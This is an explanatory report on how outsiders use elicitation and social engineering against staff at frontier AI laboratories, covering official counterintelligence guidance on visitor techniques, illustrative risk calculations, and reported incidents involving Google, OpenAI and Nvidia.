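# Elicitation and social engineering against staff at frontier AI laboratories, and whether training prevents leaks

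## What elicitation is and what AI laboratories have to protect

Elicitation means drawing protected information out of someone through conversation that seems ordinary, so that they do not notice its purpose. Intelligence services and commercial competitors both use it. Since about 2024, security researchers have warned that it also threatens frontier AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Much of what distinguishes one laboratory from another is its staff's knowledge, some of which they can reveal in a few sentences. Most of the published evidence on elicitation comes from defence, nuclear and aerospace work, and little comes from the laboratories themselves.

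The FBI (2015) describes elicitation as a "strategic use of conversation" that draws information out of people without making them feel interrogated. It can happen face to face, by phone or in writing. NCIS, the US Navy's investigative service, also lists conferences, facility tours, the street and the internet as settings. In the FBI's account, the asker can deny it, because asking about someone's work is normal, and the target may never learn that it happened. This makes elicitation hard to study as well as to stop.

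An approach is one attempt by an outsider to obtain information, or to build a relationship for that purpose, whether or not it succeeds. A disclosure occurs when protected information reaches the outsider. Approaches are much easier to count than disclosures, which matters when judging claims that training works.

### Elicitation, phishing, recruitment and theft

Elicitation is one form of social engineering, the wider practice of deceiving or pressuring people into giving up information, access or credentials. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, carried by Mint, described a training scenario that OpenAI uses with its staff. In it, a spy who regularly turns up at a San Francisco playground with a child makes small talk with an OpenAI employee and asks about work.

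Credential phishing targets a login rather than knowledge. For example, an email that looks like a notice from the IT desk leads an employee to a false sign-in page. A hardware security key can defeat that attack even when the employee believes the email. No comparable safeguard exists for a chat at a playground, where the defence depends on the employee either noticing the attempt or not knowing the secret.

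Recruiting an agent means getting someone to help knowingly. Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, passed private data about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mint's summary of the prosecutors' case. Vetting and attention to unexplained money are relevant to a case like his, but training in how to deflect nosy questions is not, because he knew what he was doing.

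In insider theft, an employee deliberately takes information, whether or not an outsider asked for it. US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI technology and sharing it with two Chinese companies, as Axios reported in *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). The natural defences against insider theft are limiting access and monitoring file transfers.

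News reports often run these categories together. Axios put "spies and employees looking to steal company secrets" under the label of insider threat, and the Mint article covers the playground stranger, a hidden recording device, the Twitter case, a theft at Google and lawsuits over poached staff together. The categories do overlap, since a friendly questioner may later offer money. But a company that halves its phishing click rate learns very little from that about what its researchers say over dinner at a conference.

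### What a conversation can carry

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what a laboratory can lose when its staff talk. The report, from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some concern the main training run, such as how to clean data or divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Others are used after that run, such as teaching a model from people's preferences between its answers. A third group makes a finished model run faster or perform better in use.

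These insights range from a tuning trick that may take a few sentences to explain to a complete training pipeline that may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Their value does not depend on their size. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which modern language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

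Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude computing capacity and data from their definition, but staff can reveal a laboratory's plans for them just as easily in conversation. The table gives illustrative remarks.

| Information | What one remark might reveal | Use to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Which stage of training produced a gain | Where to look first |
| Failed experiments | An idea that did not hold up at scale | Trials to skip |
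| Compute and release plans | The month of a planned launch | Timing of its own launch |
| Security arrangements | Which checks staff routinely skip | Planning a later intrusion |
| Access | Which team holds a method | Whom to approach next |

The last two rows look harmless to many employees because they contain no science. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies doing classified work, warned in its *BTAC Bulletin* (2025) that harmless details can serve elicitation when combined. The warning concerned what people post online, but the same reasoning applies to what they say. Under the strictest regime that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a researcher on one sensitive project would not even know who works on another.

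Model weights cannot leak through conversation. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and there can be millions, billions or even trillions of them, according to a description quoted in SecurityWeek. Reciting a trillion numbers at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Weights have to leave as files, so encryption and controls on outgoing data can protect them, but an employee might still reveal where the files are stored and who administers the servers.

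### Why "that approach did not work" is worth money

Suppose a competitor has ten candidate methods for a problem, exactly one of which works, and must test them one at a time in training runs. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 runs on average, or (n + 1)/2 for n candidates. A remark that rules out one of the failures leaves nine candidates and an average of five runs. It saves half a run however many candidates there were, which is $5 million if each run costs $10 million. Learning which method works would save 4.5 runs, or $45 million.

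The prices are invented, and real research is less tidy, but finding a method can cost far more than using it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million of training compute for the final run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it with analysts' estimates that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. That total covers everything the company did, so it doesn't isolate the cost of failed approaches, but it does show how little the cost of a final run tells us about the cost of the research behind it.

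Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a historical example in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly did. In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project had no published American figure to check against and turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb effort. Even if he overstates the effect, the words "graphite works" would have been enough to expose the mistake.

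A leaked remark is not always useful to the person who obtains it. If the remark is that an idea failed, the cause may have been a software bug or a model too small for the idea to help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, and that some insights stop giving an advantage within weeks because others find them independently.

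### Who might ask, and why researchers answer

States and rival companies are the obvious candidates to try elicitation on laboratory staff. The FBI names foreign intelligence officers and business competitors as people trained in elicitation. According to Mint, OpenAI warns about competitors and state-sponsored actors in its training sessions.

Recruiters have an obvious reason to ask candidates what they have been working on, and candidates have good reason to impress them. DCSA tells people with security clearances that a legitimate employer will respect the limits on what they can discuss during job negotiations. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that, according to friends, ByteDance had emailed basically everyone on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior posts. This account is second-hand, and a job offer is not elicitation, but interviewers following up on such offers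 would ask many technical questions of people able to answer them.

Investors want to know which laboratory is ahead, and paid-consultation firms, often called expert networks, sell them hour-long calls with specialists. Most of these calls serve an ordinary commercial purpose. They are difficult for the specialist because the client is paying for insight, and no obvious line separates general knowledge from an employer's secrets. Investment can also serve as cover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adversaries who build leverage over an organisation through apparently innocent investments or grants and later use it to force access.

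Researchers are vulnerable to elicitation partly because their profession rewards talking about their work. Conferences and poster sessions exist so that people can question each other about unpublished details, and the RAND team notes that researchers may not recognise which details are protected. This uncertainty is fairly new, because leading laboratories published most of their advances until a couple of years before *Situational Awareness* appeared. Many researchers therefore formed their habits when it was right to answer openly.

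In San Francisco, people from rival laboratories also go to the same parties, and some are close friends or share a house. They change employers often, and Mint lists several lawsuits over what departing staff allegedly took with them. Knowledge is harder to protect than files, because former employees carry it with them and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, may not realise it is proprietary. Answering an old colleague who asks "did you ever get that to work?" can disclose such knowledge even if the colleague is not a spy.

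Secrets that take little time to explain can still be kept. Aschenbrenner reports in *Situational Awareness* that people at quantitative trading firms told him they could give a competitor their firm's entire edge in an hour's conversation, yet those firms keep their secrets. He does not establish how they do it. Pay, contracts, narrow access and training could all contribute, but the example does not show how much each one matters.

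### The warnings of 2024 and what followed

Public attention first focused on model weights. In October 2023 OpenAI said it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By March 2024 concern had widened to trade secrets in general. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who had advised smaller AI companies, told Axios that some of them "just haven't thought about it at all", whereas Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years.

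RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gave the field its first widely used framework. It identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. The human-intelligence routes were bribery and willing cooperation, extortion, seduction, placing trained candidates in sensitive jobs, and leverage over a whole organisation. Elicitation was not listed separately, which was reasonable for a study of weights because staff cannot disclose a weight file in conversation.

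That June, Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner than weights, that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that a spy need only "go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders have no good way to check the prediction because successful elicitation leaves so little trace. He also wrote as an advocate. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises the essay for helping to create the national-security contest it purports to describe, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that later commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. Neither criticism undermines his observation that someone can give away a valuable method in a short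 conversation.

The same month, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, described weak security at leading laboratories after meeting insiders there. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) about staff working on laptops in Starbucks, and about a security official who saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled his laboratory's work. The second story reached the newspaper third-hand, and Gladstone named no laboratories. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. The State Department, which had coordinated with Gladstone on the inquiry, said the findings did not explicitly represent the government's views.

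In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He thought spies were almost certainly targeting companies like his. He was also asking the US government for help, and the published accounts include no documented case to support his estimate.

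In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a report on algorithmic insights as the successor to the 2024 RAND framework. They kept the framework's 38 attack routes and added six, including elicitation and the risk from former employees. They drew on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and rated it highly feasible for every class of attacker, down to a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000.

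These are the judgements of a group that included three specialists in human-intelligence attacks and one in AI research. The entry on elicitation cites a government training aid but no incident, whereas the entry on former employees cites a federal indictment. The team recommends security awareness training at the second of its five levels of protection, but its central principle for defence is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people know a complete secret, which protects a laboratory even when training fails.

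### Two open questions

The first question is whether outsiders use the techniques in counterintelligence textbooks against AI researchers, such as asking the same thing in several forms, drawing one host away from colleagues, or adding an unvetted visitor to a delegation at the last moment. Official doctrine describes what agencies warn about rather than recording cases. Reports from AI companies are the most direct evidence, but they cover only approaches that somebody noticed and made public. Older cases from nuclear, aerospace and government work can show the techniques succeeding against people with comparable secrets. Official counts of suspicious contacts indicate scale, but they rise when staff become more alert as well as when outsiders become more active.

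The second is how much training based on those techniques reduces disclosures. Laboratory experiments can measure how much people give away to a skilled questioner, usually with invented secrets and little at stake. Field trials test real employees, often with simulated phishing because clicks are easy to count. Company practice shows what AI laboratories teach and require, but there is no comparison group to show what their staff would have said without training.

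## How the visitor techniques work and why they might succeed

DCSA's *Preparing for Foreign Visitors* (2021) describes seven techniques in a sentence or two each, including repeated questioning ("peppering"), isolating a host ("divide and conquer") and substituting visitors ("switch visitors"). The pamphlet is for cleared contractors, meaning US companies and universities that the government has approved to do classified work. It also gives six pieces of advice for staff who receive a foreign delegation. It contains no cases or figures.

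The list is at least a decade old. An October 2016 copy of *Preparing for Foreign Visitors*, published by DCSA under its former name, the Defense Security Service, has the same seven techniques in almost the same words. DCSA changed the material around them. In 2021 it described the visitors' target as controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify, instead of sensitive and classified information. It told companies to plan for visitors who leave the group, and to be suspicious if anyone from a delegation contacts staff by phone, email or social media before, during or after the visit. It also warned that long-term visitors and joint-venture partners have time to befriend employees. These changes make the pamphlet more relevant to AI companies, whose secrets are mostly unclassified and whose staff meet outsiders in many places besides guided tours.

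Other agencies describe similar behaviour. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Support to Hosting Foreign Visitors*, an undated fact sheet for staff at its facilities, covers late additions to a delegation, hidden agendas and visitors who wander off. This agreement is weak evidence, because US agencies could easily have drawn on the same reports or each other's training material.

A pamphlet shows what officials warn about, but not how often anyone uses a technique or how often it works. Both editions call delegation visits one of the most frequently used ways of targeting contractors, but neither gives a number, and DCSA (2026) put résumé submission first among the methods in its latest report. Officials can also list only what somebody noticed. Staff are probably more likely to report a visitor who makes a scene than one who asks good questions over lunch, so the list probably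 overrepresents the clumsier methods.

### Peppering

In peppering, visitors ask variations of the same question, or one visitor asks several employees the same question. When a visitor keeps asking one person, each refusal takes some social effort, and each rewording tests what that person considers off limits. An engineer who has declined to say what went wrong in a training run may still nod when the visitor says, "So it wasn't the data, then."

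A visitor who puts the same question to several employees needs only one careless answer. Some employees know the rules less well than others, some are tired, and some badly want to be helpful. Each hears the question only once and so has no reason to find it odd. Refusals can be informative too. If six people chat freely about a topic and two go quiet, the visitor can guess that those two probably work on it.

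DCSA advises companies to brief everyone beforehand on what they can and cannot discuss, and to prepare standard answers to likely questions. If eight people give the same prepared answer, their replies don't vary, so visitors learn no more than they would from one person. After the visit, the company should debrief the host and all the escorts about any unusual or probing questions, which is when it can see that visitors repeated a question to several people. Although the debrief comes too late to undo any disclosure, the company can use it to learn what it may have lost and to prepare for the next delegation.

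To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a delegation asks eight employees the same question, and each independently has a 10% chance of disclosing the answer. The chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. If training halves each person's chance to 5%, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%.

Halving the individual risk thus cuts the group's risk by only about two fifths, because training sometimes stops one person from disclosing something that a colleague still discloses. To halve the group's risk, training would have to bring each person's probability of disclosure down to about 0.04. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

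| Assumption | Chance of at least one disclosure | Same, with each person's risk halved |
|---|---|---|
| Eight employees, independent answers | 57% | 34% |
| Thirty employees, independent answers | 96% | 79% |
| Eight employees who all answer alike | 10% | 5% |
| Eight employees, visitor improves with each conversation | 78% | 51% |
| Employees compare notes and stop the questions after the third | 27% | 14% |

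The eight employees' answers are unlikely to be fully independent. If they all share a belief about whether a topic is public, either everyone discloses it or nobody does, and the group's risk falls to that of one person. Real groups probably lie somewhere between these two cases. Shared training makes employees' answers more alike, which helps if the training correctly identifies which topics are confidential. If it wrongly treats a confidential topic as public, all eight employees may confirm the secret to the visitor.

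Dependence can also come from the visitor. In the fourth row, the risk rises by 0.02 with each conversation, from 0.10 for the first employee to 0.24 for the eighth, because the visitor learns from each answer how to put the question better. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021) describes one way this might happen, called bracketing. The asker suggests a range, such as 10 to 15 kilometres, instead of requesting a number, and the target replies that the figure is at the high end. The asker can then suggest a narrower range to the next person.

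Suppose an outsider knows only that a training run used between 10,000 and 90,000 chips. The outsider asks five employees, one after another, whether the true number is above or below the midpoint of the remaining range. Five honest answers narrow that range from 80,000 chips to 2,500. None of the employees has stated a figure, and each could truthfully say so to a debriefing officer.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging for a defender, because stopping the questions after the third employee reduces the group's risk more than halving each employee's risk does. Peppering makes this possible because the visitor questions many people, any of whom could report it. If each of eight employees has a 20% chance of recognising the question as an approach and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 83%. But the report has to arrive while the conversations are still going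 on, and somebody has to act on it.

People may compare notes only after they have done what was asked. LB.ua's *CNN* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a CNN investigation into suspected Chinese front companies, describes the case of Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee who received $1,200 for writing a report from open sources for what claimed to be a Malaysian think tank. Former colleagues later told him that the organisation did not exist and that its representative had contacted other Pentagon staff.

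The calculation above is too simple because it treats a disclosure as all or nothing. According to NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*, the front companies in that investigation could combine minor details from several people's reports. For an outsider collecting fragments, the number of disclosures matters more than whether there is at least one. Training that halves each person's risk also halves the average number of disclosures, from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example with eight independent employees, whereas the chance of at least one falls by only about two fifths.

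### Divide and conquer

Here a visitor corners an escort away from the group and raises topics the host has not approved. The aim is to remove what DCSA calls the escort's "safety net of assistance in answering questions". A colleague within earshot can take over an awkward question, remember that the subject is off limits or interrupt with a reminder about the time. Having a witness may also discourage the visitor from pressing. An escort who is alone has to refuse and then sit through the silence that follows. DCSA's elicitation guide lists wanting to be polite and wanting to seem competent among the tendencies that elicitors use, and a private question from a knowledgeable guest appeals to both.

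DCSA wants companies to train escorts to recognise suspicious questions. If a delegation seeks extra contact with escorts or speakers, the company should keep those conversations to the agreed topics. Escorts should also keep every visitor in sight, which is difficult while absorbed in a private conversation. One visitor's long question can therefore give another a chance to slip away, whether or not the two planned it.

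The remedy is to have enough escorts, though the pamphlet is less specific about this than other official material. In a separate brochure on visitors, the FBI tells companies to have an adequate number of escorts per visitor. The Department of Energy wants enough escorts to control a delegation that splits into several groups. If two escorts are accompanying seven visitors and one visitor draws an escort into a private conversation, the other escort has to watch six people. The FBI also considers it a warning sign when a partner company sends more representatives than a project needs, and advises hosts to refuse the unnecessary ones, which improves the ratio without taking more staff away from their work.

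### Switch visitors

A delegation using this technique adds a new member at the last minute, leaving the company little or no time to check the person against known intelligence officers. The newcomer might be an intelligence officer, or a specialist in a subject that is not on the agenda, for whom the host would have prepared differently. Either way, the technique depends on the host having to decide at reception within minutes, when checks take days. The host may also be reluctant to refuse, because the guest has travelled a long way, the meeting may matter commercially, and turning one person away would embarrass everybody.

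None of the pamphlet's six preparation steps deals with this directly. Its countermeasure, described elsewhere in the text, is to vet visitors in advance. The company tells its DCSA representative about proposed visitors, and the representative can help identify risks if there is enough time. In a draft DCSA table of countermeasures, companies submit visitors' names and other identifying information before the visit. But a list of names protects a company only if the company turns away anyone not on it. A Department of Energy rule requires hosts to refuse last-minute substitutions or additions, check each visitor's identification against the original request, and ask people who arrive unannounced to book another date.

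A fixed rule works better here than asking hosts to use their judgement. Delegations change for ordinary reasons such as illness and missed flights, so a late change is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. Hosts who must decide whether a particular newcomer looks suspicious will usually decide in the newcomer's favour. With a fixed rule, they can point to the policy instead of having to accuse anyone.

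Vetting visitors against known intelligence officers would miss many "non-traditional collectors". DCSA's *Personal Contact* distinguishes trained officers from these collectors, such as business and academic contacts who use an existing relationship to obtain information outside its scope. Classified information has a further barrier, because the host must verify beforehand that even a visitor with official permission to see it has a need to know. A company without classified work would have to create a similar restriction for itself.

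### The other four techniques

The wandering visitor uses the distraction of a large group to slip away from the escort and look for restricted areas, documents or unlocked computers. The countermeasures are keeping visitors in sight at all times and, since 2021, having a plan for when somebody disappears. In bait and switch, the visitors arrange to discuss one subject and then ask about the company's other projects. They rely on the host's courtesy and on the right experts already being in the room. Staff can fall back on agreed topics and prepared answers.

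The distraught visitor acts insulted or makes a scene when nobody answers their questions. The Department of Energy says this can make hosts so anxious to smooth things over that they disclose information. It tells hosts to recognise the confrontation as a collection technique and to ask any visitor who cannot follow the rules to leave. Some offended visitors will be sincere, but the advice still works because the host can enforce the rules without deciding who is acting.

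The seventh technique is to bring phones, cameras or thumb drives into places where the company forbids them. In an undated example from the FBI, a visitor pretended to read a text message while photographing a secret device, and engineers who received the pictures later made a similar product. The FBI concedes that it may be nearly impossible to keep out recorders disguised as pens or buttons, so it advises companies to walk the tour route in advance and make sure that visitors will not see or hear anything sensitive. That precaution also limits what a wandering visitor can pick up before anyone notices.

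### Flattery, deliberate error and assumed knowledge

Visitors use these techniques to arrange who is in the room and who can help. The FBI's elicitation brochure describes devices they can use in the conversation that follows, including flattery, deliberate false statements and assumed knowledge. DCSA's elicitation guide explains many of these devices more fully.

Flattery can start with a simple remark, such as that a piece of equipment is really cool. The target may boast in response, or may modestly credit colleagues and so reveal who did the work. CREST (2016), a British centre for research on security threats, noted briefly in its magazine that flattery improves cooperation and liking even when the target can tell it is insincere. If that holds outside experiments, training people to spot flattery will not be enough to stop it working.

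In the deliberate error technique, the elicitor says something wrong so that the target will correct it. DCSA adds that the elicitor may attribute the mistake to someone else's paper, and that this can work especially well on people who know the field. Correcting mistakes is part of a researcher's job. If a stranger claims that a certain method never works on large models, the obvious reply is that it does, and that reply gives away the information. The defence is to leave the error uncorrected, which is surprisingly hard.

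Assumed knowledge means pretending to share the target's knowledge or contacts, so that the target seems to be talking to another insider. There seems little harm in confirming something the other person already knows, but doing so tells a visitor who was guessing that the guess was right. DCSA tells employees to be wary of a casual acquaintance who appears to know more about their work than expected. The FBI mentions visitors who use a programme's internal acronyms without any obvious reason to know them. Laboratory experiments have tested a related approach, the Scharff technique, in which a friendly interviewer suggests that much is already known.

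Several other techniques in DCSA's guide suit research work. An elicitor can feign ignorance so that the target starts teaching, a tactic DCSA says is common in academia. An elicitor can also ask for comments on a paper close to the target's own work, hoping the target will use restricted results to improve it. Sharing a secret first ("I shouldn't tell you this but") makes the target feel indebted, though the secret may be worthless or false. An elicitor who complains about being behind at work invites a similar complaint, which can reveal delays and staff shortages to a competitor. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025) gives American university researchers a shorter version of these warnings, telling them to watch for subtle questions, professional requests and flattery.

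DCSA's suggested replies include changing the subject, pointing to a public website, answering vaguely, saying "I don't know" and asking "Why do you ask?" Some of these will suit researchers badly. "I don't know" isn't believable from the person who ran the experiment, and a vague answer at a poster session looks like incompetence. A prepared sentence such as "we haven't published on that" is easier to say and is true. Anyone who has to refuse a question should consider telling the security officer.

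### Likely equivalents at AI companies

DCSA wrote for defence contractors, so the AI laboratory equivalents here are inferences from its material, not reports of events. In peppering, several recruiters, or one recruiter using several names, might ask members of the same team what they have been working on. In a parallel from government, fake consulting firms recruited seven people, commissioned papers from them and pressed them for inside information, according to an FBI affidavit described in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites* (Lybrand, 2026). It is unclear whether any classified material changed hands.

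Recruiters would also be hard to detect by comparing notes. An employee who is thinking of leaving has good reason to hide a recruiter's call from colleagues, and especially from a manager. The last row of the table, in which the third employee's report ends the questioning, therefore depends on employees having a way to report such calls without revealing an interest in other jobs. OpenAI's playground scenario, which Mint reported, resembles a slower form of peppering aimed at a single employee.

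Divide and conquer needs no planning at a conference, where researchers often stand alone beside a poster and continue the discussion over dinner. DCSA's *Conferences, Conventions, or Tradeshows* warns that foreign collectors may pose as potential customers, attendees or exhibitors. Labs can't add escorts there, but researchers can still prepare answers, as DCSA (2021) also recommends for exhibitors, and perhaps go to private meetings in pairs. Neither measure removes the tension with scientific custom, since a researcher who gives only agreed answers will learn less from the other people at the conference.

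Switching visitors could be as easy as adding an extra person to a video call with a customer, cloud provider or research partner. Nobody checks identification at the start of such a call, and a participant with a vague job title and the camera off attracts little notice. To apply the Energy Department's rule, staff would compare the participants with the invitation before anyone shares technical material, and postpone that part of the discussion if they do not match. Identifying the extra person would be harder for an AI company with no classified contracts, which would have to do it alone, than for a cleared contractor, which can send names to a DCSA representative.

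## Reported approaches to people at AI companies

Few public reports describe anyone trying to draw information out of AI researchers. The clearest personal approach comes from a New York Times investigation of 2 December 2026, based on court records and more than 20 interviews. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of that investigation by the Indian news agency IANS, describes a Google engineer whom a stranger befriended at a gym. The other cases that newspapers call spying at AI companies involve malware, stolen files, a hidden recorder, intimidation, and an affair whose purpose nobody has established.

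| When | Reported event | Who says so | Disputed or unknown | Closest technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding copied confidential Google files | US prosecutors; a jury convicted him | A judge threw out the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing | Insider theft |
| 2024 | A hacking group emailed malware to OpenAI staff | OpenAI and Proofpoint, a security company | What the group wanted | Phishing |
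| 2026 | A group posed as AI experts to reach policy experts | Proofpoint | What, if anything, the targets disclosed | Impersonation |
| 2026 | A stranger befriended a Google AI engineer at a gym | The engineer and a second person | Whether she was a spy | Honey trap |
| September 2026 | Someone hid a recorder in OpenAI's offices | OpenAI and US prosecutors | The accused, Abdulrahman Alfozan, has pleaded not guilty | Eavesdropping by an insider |
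| October 2026 | A man followed and intimidated an employee of Palantir, a software company | US investigators | Whether the Russian government directed him | Intimidation |
| October–December 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive faced questions about an affair with a customer's executive | He admits the affair | Whether she worked for Chinese intelligence, and whether he disclosed anything | Honey trap |

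### The stranger at the gym

The engineer, who works in Google's AI division and spoke anonymously, said that a woman approached him at an Equinox gym in New York earlier in 2026. She told him she came from a small California town near the one where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. Key4biz, an Italian news site summarising the same investigation, adds that she claimed to share his interest in climbing, and that he turned down a dinner invitation but met her again the next day near the hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

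The two summaries differ over the invitation, perhaps only because she made more than one. More importantly, neither explains how Google reached its conclusion or who the woman worked for. A second person confirmed the engineer's account to the newspaper, which makes it more likely that these events happened but doesn't show that Google was right about her.

The coincidences alone would not justify much confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 friendly strangers at a gym is a spy, and that a spy is 100 times as likely as anyone else to present this combination of a shared home region, a shared hobby and a second meeting near the hotel. The chance that such a stranger is a spy would then be about 1%. To reach "most likely", Google's team would need further evidence, such as a false identity or an earlier report about the same woman. It may well have had some, since a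 security team can check names and compare reports, which an engineer at a gym cannot do. Reporting her was sensible either way, because it took him very little effort.

Neither summary mentions her asking about his work. The engineer described the stage before elicitation, in which an outsider builds a friendship so that later questions about work sound natural. Mark Trott, who spent more than a decade in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office and now works for a security company, has described preparation that would fit this stage. According to World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, a Chinese-language article drawing on the San Francisco Standard, he said that spies comb social media to build a profile of the target, and that they sometimes hire private detectives to learn the person's routine and then arrange a meeting that seems accidental.

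Many people post their home town or their love of climbing online. Claiming to share both seems to have made the engineer suspicious, so a stranger who claimed only one might have persuaded the engineer to have lunch.

A member of Google's security team told the New York Times that, by their estimate, suspected honey traps (attempts to use romance or sex to gain information, access or leverage) had nearly doubled over the past year. This is the only figure in these reports that bears on how common such approaches are. Key4biz adds that many of the suspected honey traps involved employees of the AI division. Neither summary gives the number of incidents, so the rise could be from four to eight or from 200 to 400.

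Even with a starting figure, the trend would be hard to interpret. IANS reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave staff new advice about strangers during 2026. If employees reported one approach in ten before that advice and one in five after it, the number of reports would double even if the number of approaches stayed the same. The AI division may also have grown. The estimate is good evidence that Google's security staff are handling more suspected cases, but much weaker evidence that spies are making more attempts.

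James Mulvenon gave a similar account from outside the laboratories. He is chief intelligence officer at Pamir Consulting, which advises US companies that invest in China, and he told The Times of London in 2025 that he was getting many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women. According to NDTV's *Spy Who Married A Techie*, he also said that two Chinese women tried to enter a conference in Virginia on the risks of Chinese investment. He said they had all the details of the event, and the organisers turned them away.

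That attempt is the closest case in these reports to an unvetted visitor arriving at the door, although the women were not joining a delegation and the event had no connection to an AI laboratory. Mulvenon inferred their purpose, and the article gives no independent evidence for it. His description is also a poor guide for hosts, because a rule that treats young Chinese women as suspect would flag a very large number of ordinary people and miss the parent in OpenAI's playground training scenario. A guest list works better because it applies to everyone.

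### Emails to AI staff and in their name

Written approaches leave better evidence than conversations because the recipient's company can keep and examine the message. In May 2024 Proofpoint described a campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. The sender used a free email account and a message about AI to persuade them to open an attached archive, which contained malware for controlling their computers remotely.

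That October, OpenAI said a group called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of operating from China, had sent emails of this kind to its employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user asking for help with a problem. OpenAI said its security systems had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes. Proofpoint had used nearly the same name for the group and identified the same malware, so the two companies were probably describing the same activity.

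The email's request for help appealed to the courtesy that elicitors also rely on, but the sender did not need a helpful reply. An employee whose reply revealed nothing about OpenAI's research could still have exposed a computer by opening the file. Filters can stop such an email before anyone reads it. The campaign is more than two years old, so it is better evidence of what one group tried in 2024 than of what laboratory staff face now.

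Proofpoint's 2026 report describes a group it calls TA419 that targeted policy experts rather than laboratory staff. The group impersonated AI experts, reportedly including an Anthropic executive. Policy experts may have valuable information, such as the contents of draft rules or what a company has told officials in private, and most would be pleased to hear from a senior person at a leading laboratory. Training Anthropic's staff would not protect these experts, because the group needed only the company's reputation, not a mistake by an employee. Anthropic could do more by giving its outside contacts a way to check that a message is genuine.

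### Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs the chips on which many laboratories train their models. In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times and other outlets reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who until 2025 was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company and Nvidia customer. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia's chips to China.

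Huang resigned, and 11 days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back. The Albanian news site Albeu reports in *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* that the board cited guidance from senior levels of the US government that his return posed no risk to national security. That guidance doesn't settle what, if anything, he told Alice Huang during the affair.

Accounts of the allegation against her differ. In KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, which does not necessarily mean she worked for it. IANS reports that officials believe she is an intelligence asset, and that on 5 November three House committee chairmen more cautiously called her a "publicly reported" asset.

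China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. The FBI was still looking into her alleged links to the Chinese government.

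Jensen Huang answered questions from House committee leaders in private on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the senators that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, that he had not believed she was a spy, and that the US government had never given him a "defensive intelligence briefing" about her. He admitted the affair. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that he also conceded he had not told Nvidia's board about it. Senators of both parties were openly sceptical, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang that he did not believe a word of his testimony.

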